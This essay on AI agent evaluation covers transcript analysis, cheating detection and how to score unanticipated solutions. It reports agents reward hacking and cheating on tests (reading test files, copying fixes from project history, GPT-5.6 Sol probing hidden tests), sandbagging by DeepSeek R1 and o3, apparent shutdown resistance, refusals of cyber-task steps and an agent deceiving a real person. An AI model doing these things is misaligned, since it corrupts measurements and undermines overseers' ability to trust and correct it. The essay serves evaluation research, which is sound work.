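According to the AI Security Institute's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, each transcript fills dozens of pages. Some are now far longer. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) examines a single run of a machine-learning research task that produced almost 13 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. If a token is about three-quarters of a word, a person reading 250 words a minute would need around 650 hours to read it all.

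Evaluators therefore have to choose which transcripts to read. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer et al., 2026) suggests sampling transcripts of different lengths and scores, including runs that nearly reached a limit. It also recommends looking at successes that took suspiciously few steps and at agents that solved hard tasks but failed easy ones. Quick successes are worth checking for unanticipated solutions because a shortcut usually saves steps. Checking only those would miss an unanticipated solution that takes as many steps as the intended one.

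### What scanners flag and miss

A scanner is a program that goes through transcripts and flags passages. The simplest kind searches for fixed words. Dubois and colleagues tried this after models scored unexpectedly low on a set of cybersecurity challenges. They read some of the failed attempts and found that agents had refused to take key steps, often calling them "too dangerous". They then searched all the transcripts for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry", but the search missed clear refusals that were worded differently.

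A language model can recognise a refusal however the agent phrases it. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports 21,730 agent runs across nine benchmarks. The researchers used Docent, a tool that relies on language models, to examine the transcripts from four of the benchmarks. Some agents had looked up the benchmark's answers on the Hugging Face website instead of solving the task. Others had booked flights with the wrong credit card. The analysis also showed, after the researchers had paid for the runs, that the software around one agent had leaked test data to it.

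A scanner that sorts behaviour into fixed categories may hide anything that doesn't fit them. Transect, for example, divides a run into phases and gives each a label from a list that the evaluator wrote beforehand. In the research run, the labels showed a lot of operational work and manuscript writing but little sustained effort to generate hypotheses. That finding is useful, but it depended on someone having thought to include hypothesis generation in the list. Dubois and colleagues suggest adding an "other" category and having the scanner explain each use of it.

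Software can also derive the categories from the transcripts. *Using Grounded Theory for Agent Behavior Analysis at Scale* (2026) compares the categories from one such system, AutoTraceGT, with failure types that experts found by reading roughly 500 runs from each of three benchmarks. AutoTraceGT's categories covered at least 70 per cent of the experts' types on every benchmark, and 90.9 per cent on the best. The system matched the experts' explanations for 58 to 88 per cent of individual runs. It also produced categories that the experts didn't have, though some of these may be mistakes or different names for the same thing.

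People still have to check the labels. The system in *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (2026) makes this easier by attaching a quotation from the transcript to each label. Comparing the answers of several judge models is of limited help. Pilditch and colleagues warn that judges can agree and still be wrong, so showing that they are right requires comparing their answers with the correct one, usually an expert's judgement.

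Evaluators can also look for activities unrelated to the task. In *AgentSpy* (2026), two people who reviewed such activities found agents exploring the directories around their workspace and using irrelevant online services. In six tasks, all with the model deepseek-v4-flash, the agent read the test files that determined its score. A pass rate would not show that an agent had done this.

### Measured recall and false alarms

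*Lightweight, Rubric-Guided Trajectory Evaluation for Production AI Agents* (2026) measured how often its evaluator flagged a problem in failed runs. Using only status information and no language model, the evaluator flagged 56.8 per cent of 44 runs on general tasks and 31.0 per cent of 29 runs in a simulated shop. With DeepSeek-v3.2 as the judge, it flagged 72.4 per cent of the shop runs, while another tool, AgentRx, flagged 86.2 per cent, a difference of four runs. Because every run in the test had failed, the results measure recall but not false alarms, and an evaluator that flagged everything would have scored 100 per cent.

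In *Hodoscope*, Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026) tested judges on ImpossibleBench, a set of coding tasks that an agent can pass only by cheating. The table gives the percentage of cheating runs each judge caught with its threshold set so that it wrongly flagged 5 per cent of honest runs. In the last column, the judge's instructions also included six examples of cheating.

| Judge | Ordinary instructions | With examples |
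|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.3 | 43.7 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 70.6 | 65.0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, high reasoning | 86.0 | 58.0 |

The examples helped GPT-4.1 but made the strongest judge much worse. Zhong and colleagues think the examples may have narrowed its attention to those particular kinds of cheating. If so, describing unexpected behaviour that has already been found could make a judge less likely to notice new kinds.

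Even a judge with the best rates in the table would raise many false alarms when cheating is rare. Suppose an agent cheats in ten of 1,000 runs. The judge would catch eight or nine of the ten but would also flag about 50 of the 990 honest runs, so only about one in seven flagged runs would involve cheating. Reading the roughly 58 flagged transcripts would still be much less work than reading all 1,000.

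### Finding behaviour that nobody has described

These judges were at least looking for cheating. Zhong and colleagues also showed Claude Opus 4.6 an action in which a coding agent used git log, which lists a project's past changes, to find the official fix for the bug it was meant to repair. The model called this "a routine investigation step". It recognised the problem only after the researchers gave it a report describing the exploit.

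Their tool, Hodoscope, doesn't try to decide what is suspicious. It compares groups of runs, such as several models on the same benchmark, and shows a person what one group does unusually often. It works in four steps:

1. A language model summarises each action in a few words, leaving out details such as file names.
2. The software places the summaries on a map, with similar actions close together.
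3. At each point, it subtracts the average density of the other groups from the density of the group under study.
4. A person reads examples from the areas with the largest differences.

Suppose 8 per cent of one model's actions fall in one area of the map, compared with 0, 1 and 2 per cent for three other models. That is 7 percentage points above the other models' average of 1 per cent, so the area is worth examining.

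Hodoscope found a previously unknown fault in Commit0, a benchmark that deletes code from a project and asks agents to rewrite it. The project's history still contained the original code, and one model, MiniMax-M2.5, read it unusually often. After the maintainers removed the history, the model's score fell from 50.0 to 18.8 per cent, and its running time rose from 376 to 1,404 seconds. Four other models lost about 12 percentage points each.

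The researchers then measured how many actions a person would have to read before reaching the first clear case of cheating.

| Test | Hodoscope's order | Random order |
|---|---|---|
| Commit0 | 1 | 6 |
| ImpossibleBench | 4 | 91 |
| A coding model with access to past fixes | 3 | 29 |

These figures come from faults that a simple rule could identify afterwards, and in each case the researchers looked at the group known to cheat. The Commit0 discovery is more convincing because nobody had told them what to look for.

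The method works poorly when every group behaves the same way, because there is no difference to find. It can also miss a behaviour that occurs in only one run. Because it examines actions separately, it would probably also struggle with a new combination of ordinary actions. Claude Opus 4.5's airline solution, for example, combined a cabin upgrade with a flight change, neither of which is strange by itself.

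An evaluator with one long run has no comparison group. Kapoor and colleagues, who found the invented phone number in the iPhone experiment by reviewing its logs, acknowledge that no analysis is sure to find everything important in a long transcript. They recommend publishing the logs so that others can examine them too.

### Novelty relative to an observer's predictions

With all these tools, a person still has to judge whether a behaviour is new. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) offers a measure of novelty based on how badly an observer predicts what a system will produce next.

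The system produces a series of items, such as successive versions of an agent during training. After seeing the first t items, the observer predicts item T, and a loss function ℓ(t, T) measures the error. The series is novel if, for every t and every T > t, there is some later item T′ for which

E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].

E means the average over random variation. In words, an observer who stops learning at any point will always meet something harder to predict further on. The series is learnable if, for all t < t′ < T,

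E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

Hughes and colleagues call a system open-ended if the series of items it produces is both novel and learnable. A series is learnable if seeing more of it makes any given later item easier to predict.

The second condition rules out noise. A television showing random dots is unpredictable in detail, but an observer soon learns the overall pattern and has nothing more to discover. If someone keeps switching the television to arbitrary new kinds of noise, the observer will keep being surprised, but watching earlier channels won't help them predict later ones.

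Whether something is novel and learnable depends on the observer. A new aircraft design is novel to both a mouse and an engineering student, but only the student can learn from it. The judgement also depends on the loss function, which determines which features matter. Hughes and colleagues require the observer to set the loss function without any knowledge of the system. An evaluator who writes and dates a list of expected solutions follows much the same rule.

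Evaluators identify unexpected behaviour by comparing a run with a prediction, whereas the novelty scores used for search measure how far a run is from earlier runs. If an agent pushes a box two metres, then four, then six in successive runs, the third run is unlike the first two, but anyone who noticed the pattern could have predicted it.

To apply the definition to hide-and-seek, an evaluator could show an observer recordings from the first 100 million games and ask for predictions about later ones. Asking whether a seeker will ever ride a box would suggest the behaviour to the observer. The evaluator could instead ask where every object will be ten seconds later, but the prediction error would then include many details that nobody cares about.

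Hughes and colleagues suggest three kinds of practical observer: people, language models and statistical models that learn as they go. People are expensive. A language model may have been trained on descriptions of box surfing, which would make it a poor observer of this game. A statistical model trained on earlier transcripts could flag actions it had given a low probability, but many would be harmless accidents such as random file names. An evaluator could then train the model on some of the flagged runs and test it on the rest. If its predictions improve, the runs probably contain a pattern.

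The full definition of open-endedness requires surprises to continue for ever, which no experiment can confirm. Hughes and colleagues therefore also define a version with a time limit. They estimate that AdA, DeepMind's agent for the XLand tasks, stayed open-ended for about a month of training before the novelty began to level off. They based this estimate on published results and did not measure an observer's predictions.

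The definition also doesn't guarantee that a system has explored all its possibilities. Programs modelled on AlphaZero play Go far better than people do, yet researchers found strategies that beat them and that amateurs can learn.

### Testing an explanation

Evaluators can look for the cause of an unexpected behaviour in the agent's written reasoning, but Cherep and colleagues warn that a language model's plausible explanation may not match how it reached its decision. They also consider reading a few transcripts unreliable and prone to confirmation bias.

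A stronger method is to change one feature of the environment, write down what each explanation predicts, and then run the agent again. Suppose an agent in the room with the wall props the ramp on the box. It may have worked out that it needs more height, or it may be repeating a sequence it learned in training.

| Change to the room | If it is solving a height problem | If it is repeating a sequence |
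|---|---|---|
| Lower the wall so that the ramp alone is enough | It leaves the box alone | It still uses the box |
| Replace the box with a crate of another shape but the same height | It uses the crate | It probably gets stuck |

Cherep and colleagues give the example of two customer-service agents that both get good ratings. One listens to complaints and works out a solution, while the other immediately offers a refund. An evaluator can vary how complicated the complaint is and count the exchanges before the agent settles it. If the number never changes, the agent is probably following a script.

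They define such a test formally as a function B, calculated from the agent's actions. If two agents differ in the property of interest φ, the test must tell them apart:

φ(A) ≠ φ(B′) ⇒ B(A) ≠ B(B′),

where A and B′ are the two agents. This is a minimum requirement. A complete transcript would usually satisfy it, because transcripts from different agents nearly always differ in some way. A useful test should also give similar results for agents that share the property.

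Evaluators need enough reruns to separate a real change from luck. Suppose an agent takes a shortcut in three of ten runs, and in none of ten after a change to the environment. If the change had no effect, the chance that all three shortcuts would fall in the first ten runs is

C(10, 3) / C(20, 3) = 120 / 1,140,

or about 11 per cent. With six shortcuts in 20 runs and none in the next 20, it drops to 1 per cent.

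### Ruling out ordinary causes

Explanations that involve an agent's motives need particular care. In an Alignment Forum post, Gerson and Aditya draw five principles from building more than 20 environments for investigating why models misbehave. Two are for choosing a behaviour to investigate, which should have several plausible causes and should not follow from a well-known tendency such as honesty. The other three rule out ordinary explanations, so they are also useful to an evaluator who finds strange behaviour by accident.

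Instructions should have one clear meaning. Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, reported that models resisted being shut down, which looked like self-preservation. But the instructions hadn't made clear whether finishing the task or allowing the shutdown took priority. When the instructions explicitly gave priority to the shutdown, the resistance disappeared.

The environment should not suggest the behaviour. In one of Gerson and Aditya's environments, a model had to report on every file in a folder. One file contained a note from an earlier copy of the model, which warned that reporting certain files would lead to retraining and told the reader to leave the note itself out. A model that left the note out might have wanted to avoid retraining, or it might have simply followed the note's instruction.

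The situation should also be realistic. In a number-guessing game, some models read the answer from a file whose location appeared in the game's code. A model could reasonably think such an obvious leak was part of the puzzle. Small details can also reveal that a situation is a test. Dubois and colleagues mention a benchmark whose error messages showed file paths containing the word "benchmark".

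Eliciting surprising behaviour can conflict with keeping an evaluation realistic. Gerson and Aditya give the example of the number game, which produces surprising behaviour but is unrealistic. They find that current models rarely misbehave consistently unless the situation is somewhat contrived.

### A worked case of deliberate underperformance

Gerson and Aditya's main example concerns sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. DeepSeek R1 learned that an arithmetic test would decide whether it could be deployed. A documentation file added that a model scoring above 50 per cent would not be deployed and would have some of its knowledge removed. DeepSeek R1 could score close to 100 per cent, but it scored 50 per cent or less in about 60 per cent of runs. One explanation for the low scores was self-preservation.

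R1's reasoning suggested another explanation. It often quoted a sentence about finding out whether the model was ready for deployment or needed more training. Together with the rule about scoring above 50 per cent, that sentence could mean that the user wanted a low score.

Gerson and Aditya tested this idea with two new versions. Both removed the ambiguous phrase about deployment and made the documentation longer. The first also labelled the section on consequences as intended for developers, to be ignored by models. The second moved that section to a list of past changes, with a note that the policy still applied. R1's sandbagging rate fell to 6.5 per cent in the first version and 4.2 per cent in the second, close to how often it scored low when it had a reason to do well. For OpenAI's o3, the rate fell from 31.6 per cent to zero.

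Gerson and Aditya conclude that confusion about the user's wishes fully explained the behaviour. The drop is large enough to make confusion a strong candidate, but each version changed several things at once. The longer documentation and the new position or label also made the consequences easier to overlook or dismiss. A model that wanted to protect itself might have stopped sandbagging because it no longer took the threat seriously.

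A cleaner test would leave the consequences unchanged and add only a sentence asking the model to answer as many questions correctly as it could. Sandbagging should then fall sharply if R1 had been confused, but continue if it was protecting itself, because the threat would be just as clear. Another version could keep the ambiguous sentence and hide the consequences, to show how much their prominence matters.

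## How unanticipated solutions should count in a capability score

Even after explaining a behaviour, evaluators must still decide how to score it. If DeepSeek R1 got half its sums wrong because it inferred that the user wanted a low mark, its score accurately records the run but is a poor estimate of its arithmetic ability. Successful runs can be just as misleading, because an agent may reach the goal without using the ability the test was meant to measure.

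### Four questions about an unforeseen solution

An evaluator can sort most unforeseen solutions by asking four questions:

1. Did it achieve the task's purpose?
2. Was it within scope?
3. Does it depend on an environment flaw?
4. Does it use the capability being measured?

A task's purpose may go beyond what the scorer checks, as it did for the coding agent that passed its tests by hard-coding the expected answers. The evaluator can check whether a solution depends on a flaw by asking if it would still work once the flaw was fixed. To check whether the solution uses the capability being measured, they can ask if an agent without that capability could have done the same.

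| Behaviour | Purpose achieved | Within scope | Depends on a flaw | Uses the capability | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent in the room uses the box as a step | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Valid unanticipated solution |
| The physics engine throws the agent through the wall | In position only | Yes | Yes | No | Exploit |
| A coding agent copies the official fix from a project's history | Yes | Depends on the instructions | Yes | No | Exploit |
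| A hacking agent gets a password by deceiving a real person outside the test | Yes | No | No | Yes | Rule violation |
| A coding agent finds the answer on a website it may use | Yes | Yes | No | No | Completed, but uninformative |

The hacking agent shows why evaluators should record what an agent can do separately from what it is permitted to do. Deceiving a real person takes skill, and anyone assessing how dangerous the agent is needs to know about it. An agent in the UK AI Security Institute's cyber evaluation raised the same concern when it tried to deceive a software reviewer. But if the evaluator counts such a run as a pass, developers who select models by their scores will favour agents that deceive people. The evaluator should therefore give the run no credit towards the score but still report the deception as a capability.

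Whether a solution uses the capability being tested depends on the test. Breaking into the server that holds the answers shows very little about an agent's ability to fix bugs. In a hacking test, it is close to the ability being tested, though it may still be out of scope. Some runs belong in two categories because the agent uses a flaw to do something the instructions forbid. The evaluator should record both categories.

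### One hundred runs and four scores

Suppose an agent attempts a task 100 times. It uses the intended solution in 40 runs, a valid unanticipated solution in 15 and an exploit in 20, and it fails in the other 25. Its score depends on how the scoring rule treats each of these outcomes.

| Scoring rule | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Count only runs that match the intended solution | 40 / 100 | 40% |
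| Count every run that reaches the outcome, without checking how | 75 / 100 | 75% |
| Review the runs and count only valid solutions | 55 / 100 | 55% |
| Discard the exploit runs and count valid solutions among the rest | 55 / 80 | 69% |

The 40 per cent score is too low, because it treats 15 good solutions as failures. The other three scores differ only in how they treat the 20 exploit runs. Nobody knows what the agent would have done in those runs if the flaw had not been there. If it would have found a valid solution in a fraction q of them, then

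score without the flaw = (55 + 20q) / 100.

Let q be the share of the 20 exploit runs in which the agent would have succeeded without the exploit. Counting those runs as failures gives a score of 55 per cent and assumes that q is 0, while counting them as successes gives 75 per cent and assumes that q is 1. Discarding them assumes that q is 0.69, the agent's success rate in the other 80 runs. That is reasonable if the agent uses the exploit at random, but if it uses the exploit mainly when it is stuck, q is probably lower.

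Discarding runs also changes the mix of tasks. Suppose the agent made 50 runs on an easy task and 50 on a hard one, and all 20 exploits were on the hard one. It solved the easy task properly in 45 runs and the hard task in 10. Discarding the exploit runs raises its success rate on the hard task from 20 to 33 per cent and leaves 80 runs, 50 of them easy. The agent's score over those 80 runs is 69 per cent, but giving the two tasks equal weight would reduce it to 62 per cent.

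### GPT-5.6 Sol's three time horizons

The treatment of exploits made a much bigger difference in June 2026, when METR (2026), a research organisation that tests advanced models, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR's main measure is the time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* defines the 50 per cent time horizon as the time people typically take to complete tasks on which a model has a 50 per cent success rate. It measures the difficulty of the tasks, which an agent may finish much faster than a person.

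METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks and records how long they take. It then runs the agent six times on each task and fits a curve in which the chance of success falls as the human time increases. With time on a logarithmic scale, such a curve has the form

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β),

where t is the human time for the task, h is the time horizon and β sets how steeply the curve falls. When t equals h, the chance is 50 per cent. Language models, keyword searches and staff all flag runs that may involve cheating, and several people check the flagged runs before METR changes a score.

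METR counts a model as cheating when it improves its result by exploiting bugs in the environment or using strategies that the task disallows. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

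| Treatment of cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | – |

The top of the second interval, 11,400 hours, is about five and a half years of full-time work. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, while 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks. In a note on the limits of time horizons, METR (2026) says its error bars have historically been about a factor of two in each direction, and wider for recent models. Here, the scoring rule alone changes the estimate by a factor of about 24.

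METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement, because the result depends heavily on how METR detects and treats cheating. The highest is far beyond the range the tasks can measure, and METR calls anything above 16 hours unreliable. Discarding the cheating runs leaves no data for several informative long tasks. The 11.3-hour figure is within the range, but it comes from counting every detected cheat as a failure, even though the agent might have been able to do the task honestly. It would be too high if some cheating went undetected.

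The formula shows why estimates at the long end are fragile. The table gives the success rates implied by each horizon, with β set to 1 for illustration.

| Time horizon | 1-hour tasks | 8-hour tasks | 32-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.3 hours | 92% | 59% | 26% |
| 71 hours | 99% | 90% | 69% |
| 270 hours | almost 100% | 97% | 89% |

Models with time horizons of 71 and 270 hours differ by only 7 percentage points in their success rate on eight-hour tasks. After its January update, the test suite had 31 tasks that would take people eight hours or more, according to METR (2026). At six runs each, that is 186 runs, so scoring a dozen or so of them differently could move the horizon estimate by a hundred hours or more.

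METR instead judged GPT-5.6 Sol by benchmark scores that OpenAI shared and by the long-term trend. It believed the model was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks. That conclusion seems sensible, though OpenAI supplied some of the evidence and had to approve the post before publication. METR reports that the review did not change its conclusions. It also thinks that prompts and the exact wording of tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so different instructions might have changed all three figures.

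### A loophole in an airline's policy

GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating was fairly clear-cut, but people can reasonably disagree about whether Claude Opus 4.5 did anything wrong in the τ²-bench airline test. Changes to basic-economy flights were banned, and the model got round the ban by upgrading the customer's cabin first.

Anthropic has described this behaviour in two ways. Its launch post, *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5*, calls the upgrade an "insightful (and legitimate)" solution that the benchmark marked as a failure because it was unanticipated. The post adds that in other contexts, finding clever paths around intended constraints could count as reward hacking (gaming the rules or the objective). In the system card, Anthropic writes that the model exploited loopholes even when this conflicted with the policy's apparent intent. The card also describes a second loophole, in which the model cancelled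 a booking and made a new one, reasoning that this was not a "modification".

Three of the four questions are fairly easy to answer for the cabin upgrade. The customer gets the new flight, each step is within the written policy, and the agent has to read that policy closely and plan ahead. Whether the solution depends on a flaw is harder to say. It is valid if the wording of the policy is the rule, but it exploits a gap in the wording if the designers meant to prevent every change to a basic-economy flight.

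The best verdict is probably "disputed", followed by a rerun with a clearer policy. METR gives similar advice in its guidelines for testing capabilities. If an agent gets a low score for a reasonable interpretation of ambiguous instructions, METR considers this a bug in the task. The evaluator can then fix the bug and rerun the task, patch over the failure and let the agent continue, or count the run as a success. METR had not tested these guidelines in a full evaluation and describes them as reasoned guesses.

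Anthropic also wrote a corrected version of the airline tasks and submitted it to the benchmark's developers. The table shows the percentage of tasks passed.

| Model | Original | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70.1 | 87.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.0 | 77.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 63.0 | 77.9 |

(A footnote in the same card gives 67.9 as the original score for Opus 4.5.)

The corrections changed how the models compare. Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 were level on the original tasks but 10 points apart on the corrected ones, and Sonnet 4.5 went from 7 points ahead of Opus 4.1 to slightly behind it. The loopholes may not explain all of Opus 4.5's gain, because Anthropic also fixed other faults in the tasks and the grading. The older τ-bench had such faults too. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's page *Benchmark: τ-bench (airline, original)* reports known problems in 24 of the benchmark's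 50 airline tasks.

Anthropic made the corrections, and its newest model gained the most from them. A model that finds more loopholes has more to gain when the scorer stops penalising them, so this doesn't show favouritism. Still, the comparison would be more convincing if someone with no model in the test had made the corrections. Anthropic advises against using the original airline section to compare models.

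### Tests that reject correct repairs

The airline agent could read the policy that the scorer enforced, but in SWE-bench Verified, agents can fail because of requirements that the task never mentions. For each of the benchmark's 500 problems, the agent gets a description of a bug and the project's code, and its repair must pass hidden tests.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked the faults they reported.

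| Fault | Share of audited problems | Number of problems |
|---|---|---|
| Tests too narrow: they require one particular implementation | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests too wide: they check features that the description doesn't mention | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other | 5.1% | 7 |
| Total | 59.4% | 82 |

In one problem with narrow tests, the test file imports a function called get_annotation. The description never mentions this name, so a correct fix fails if it gives the function another name. In a problem with wide tests, the official fix dealt with three bugs. The description covers only one, but the tests check all three.

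OpenAI chose problems that a model often failed, so the 59.4 per cent doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 faulty problems are 16.4 per cent of the 500. If no agent could pass any of them, the highest possible score would be 83.6 per cent, not far above the best result at the time, 80.9 per cent.

Some agents did pass problems like these, but by remembering details of the software. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter called edit_only, which the task description did not explicitly specify. GPT-5.2's written reasoning shows that it knew about the parameter from the software's later release notes. An agent that fixed the bug another way would have failed, so the strict test measured memory instead of the ability to repair software.

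An audit of failures can find tests that are too strict, but not tests that are too lenient. METR's guidelines have a similar gap because they call for evaluators to read every run that scored below the maximum, and an exploit often earns the maximum. The guidelines partly make up for this by listing warning signs, such as an agent doing much better on one task than on others of similar difficulty, or getting erratic scores like 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 on the same task.

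Careful review did not prevent these faults. OpenAI created the Verified set in 2024 partly because the original benchmark's tests were often too specific, and three experts reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems. Some of the remaining faults were probably hard to see until agents produced correct repairs that differed from the official ones.

### Scoring when nobody knows the best answer

A scorer can avoid preferring one implementation by measuring how good the result is. Mang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *FrontierCS*, do this for 156 computer science problems with no known best solution, such as packing shapes into the smallest possible rectangle. The agent submits a program. The scorer first checks that the program's output is valid, then compares its quality with two reference points. For many of the problems,

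score = 100 × (v − v_base) / (v_ref − v_base),

where v is the value of the agent's solution, v_base is the value of a trivial solution and v_ref is the value of an expert's solution. The scorer limits the result to between 0 and 100. Suppose the task is to fill a bag with the most valuable treasure it can carry. If a trivial method packs treasure worth 600 and the expert's method packs 1,000, a program that packs 900 scores 75.

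This formula scores an unanticipated method the same way as any other. In the real version of the treasure problem, the expert's program makes random improvements until time runs out. GPT-5 wrote a program that searches systematically through possible item counts. That program scored 74, and nobody had to decide whether systematic search was acceptable.

Graded scores also show differences that a pass mark would not. In tests from December 2025, with one attempt and no tools, Gemini 3.0 Pro beat the trivial solution on 65 per cent of the algorithmic problems but averaged only 29 points.

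One drawback of the basic formula is that a program that beats the expert gets the same 100 points as one that only equals them. The cap on ARC-AGI-3 scores has a similar effect. Evaluators who are looking for unanticipated solutions should leave room above the expert, as Mang and colleagues do in a problem about packing n squares, each with sides of length 1, into the smallest square container. The best human solution earns 95 points. If its container has side s and the agent finds a smaller one with side L, then

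score = 95 + 5 × min(1, 1.1 × (s − L) / (s − √n)).

The squares have a total area of n, so no container can have a side shorter than √n. An agent that closes half the gap between the human record and this limit scores 97.75.

When models approach the expert's level, Mang and colleagues may replace the reference solution with a better one, which changes the meaning of every score. If a new expert solution packs treasure worth 1,100, the program that packs 900 drops from 75 points to 60 even though it hasn't changed. The evaluator should rescore earlier submissions, which is easy here because the agents' programs can be rerun.

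Measuring quality doesn't prevent exploits. If the validity check has a bug, a program could earn full marks for an impossible packing, much as a numerical error once produced perfect scores for simulated aircraft landings. A result far better than the expert's therefore needs a closer check than an ordinary one. The method also needs a numerical measure of quality, which is hard to find for a task like helping a distressed airline customer.

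### The dispute over how strict to be

Lenient scoring is most justified when the evaluator wants to know how dangerous an agent could be. An agent that finds a way through a test's defences has shown some capability, and a strict score might make it look weak. Under METR's guidelines, which lean towards leniency, researchers should not use their discretion over excluded or repeated runs to lower the total score, and a significantly lower score after excluding or repeating runs is evidence of gaming.

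That rule suits a developer with a reason to make its model look less capable, for example to stay below a safety threshold. A developer that wants to advertise its model has the opposite incentive. Lenient scoring would also reward agents for finding faults in tests, so the score may measure the faults more than the agent. Lenient scoring gave GPT-5.6 Sol a time horizon of over 270 hours, which METR does not believe.

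Strict scoring avoids this problem but misses real capability. If only the intended solution had counted, the agent in the 100-run example would have lost 15 valid successes. Even a reviewer who accepts those successes can underestimate the agent, because it may have used an exploit on a task it could have completed properly.

Judging each case after the run seems to solve both problems, but the judge then knows the results. Suppose agent A is the agent from the 100-run example, and agent B has 52 intended solutions, 6 valid unanticipated ones, 2 exploits and 40 failures.

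| Scoring rule | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Intended solution only | 40% | 52% |
| Unchecked outcome | 75% | 60% |
| Valid solutions after review | 55% | 58% |
| Exploit runs discarded | 69% | 59% |

Someone who saw these figures before choosing a rule could make either agent the winner. This could happen without dishonesty, because an evaluator who is disappointed by a result may look harder for faults in the scorer than one who is pleased with it.

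Refusing to revise a scorer would be worse, because it would leave known faults in place. In its January update, METR removed 15 of its original 170 tasks and changed 53 others, generally because the description was confusing, the task was easy to cheat on or the scorer had errors. Evaluators should make such repairs without letting the results influence them.

### Setting the rules before seeing the results

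Designers can't list solutions they haven't thought of, but they can decide how to classify them. Before the first run, they can write down the task's purpose, its scope, the capability it measures and how each category of solution will count. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes a coding benchmark with a rule that distinguishes legitimate use of the internet from consulting sources that contain the solution. Runs flagged for unfair use get zero. The rule covers even websites that the designers have never heard of. An "undecided" category is also useful, so that reviewers don't have to force a case like the airline loophole into one of the others.

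Reviewers should not know which model produced a run or how their verdict will affect the comparison. Blind review is imperfect, because a reviewer may recognise a model from the way it writes. Suppose two reviewers separately examine the 35 unanticipated successes in the 100-run example. They agree that 13 are valid and 17 are exploits, but disagree about the other 5. The score is then between 53 and 58 per cent, depending on how those five runs are judged, and the evaluator can publish that range.

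The evaluator should also publish the number of runs in each category. A reader who sees 40 intended solutions, 15 valid unanticipated ones, 20 exploits and 25 failures can apply a different scoring rule, which they could not do with only a single score of 55 per cent. METR similarly published three time horizons.

The number of exploits is evidence of a model's propensity to use them. In the example, 20 of the 75 runs that reached the outcome, or 27 per cent, did so through an exploit. But a lower number in a later model would not necessarily be an improvement. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved fairly openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also detect more serious problems. If future models showed much less of this behaviour, METR would worry that they had learned to hide it.

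After repairing a flaw, the evaluator should run every agent again on the affected tasks. The success rate can then be observed directly, without guessing q, the share of exploit runs that would otherwise have succeeded. If the agent in the example succeeds in 66 of 100 new runs, its score is 66 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 57 to 75. Halving that interval would take about 400 runs in total.

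Repeating only the failed runs would be unfair, because it gives the agent a second chance. If each of the 25 failures had a 55 per cent chance of success on the repeat, the score would rise from 55 to about 69 per cent even if the agent had not improved. The evaluator should also keep the old results under the old version's name, as METR does with Time Horizon 1.0 and 1.1, so that nobody mistakes a change in the test for a change in the models.
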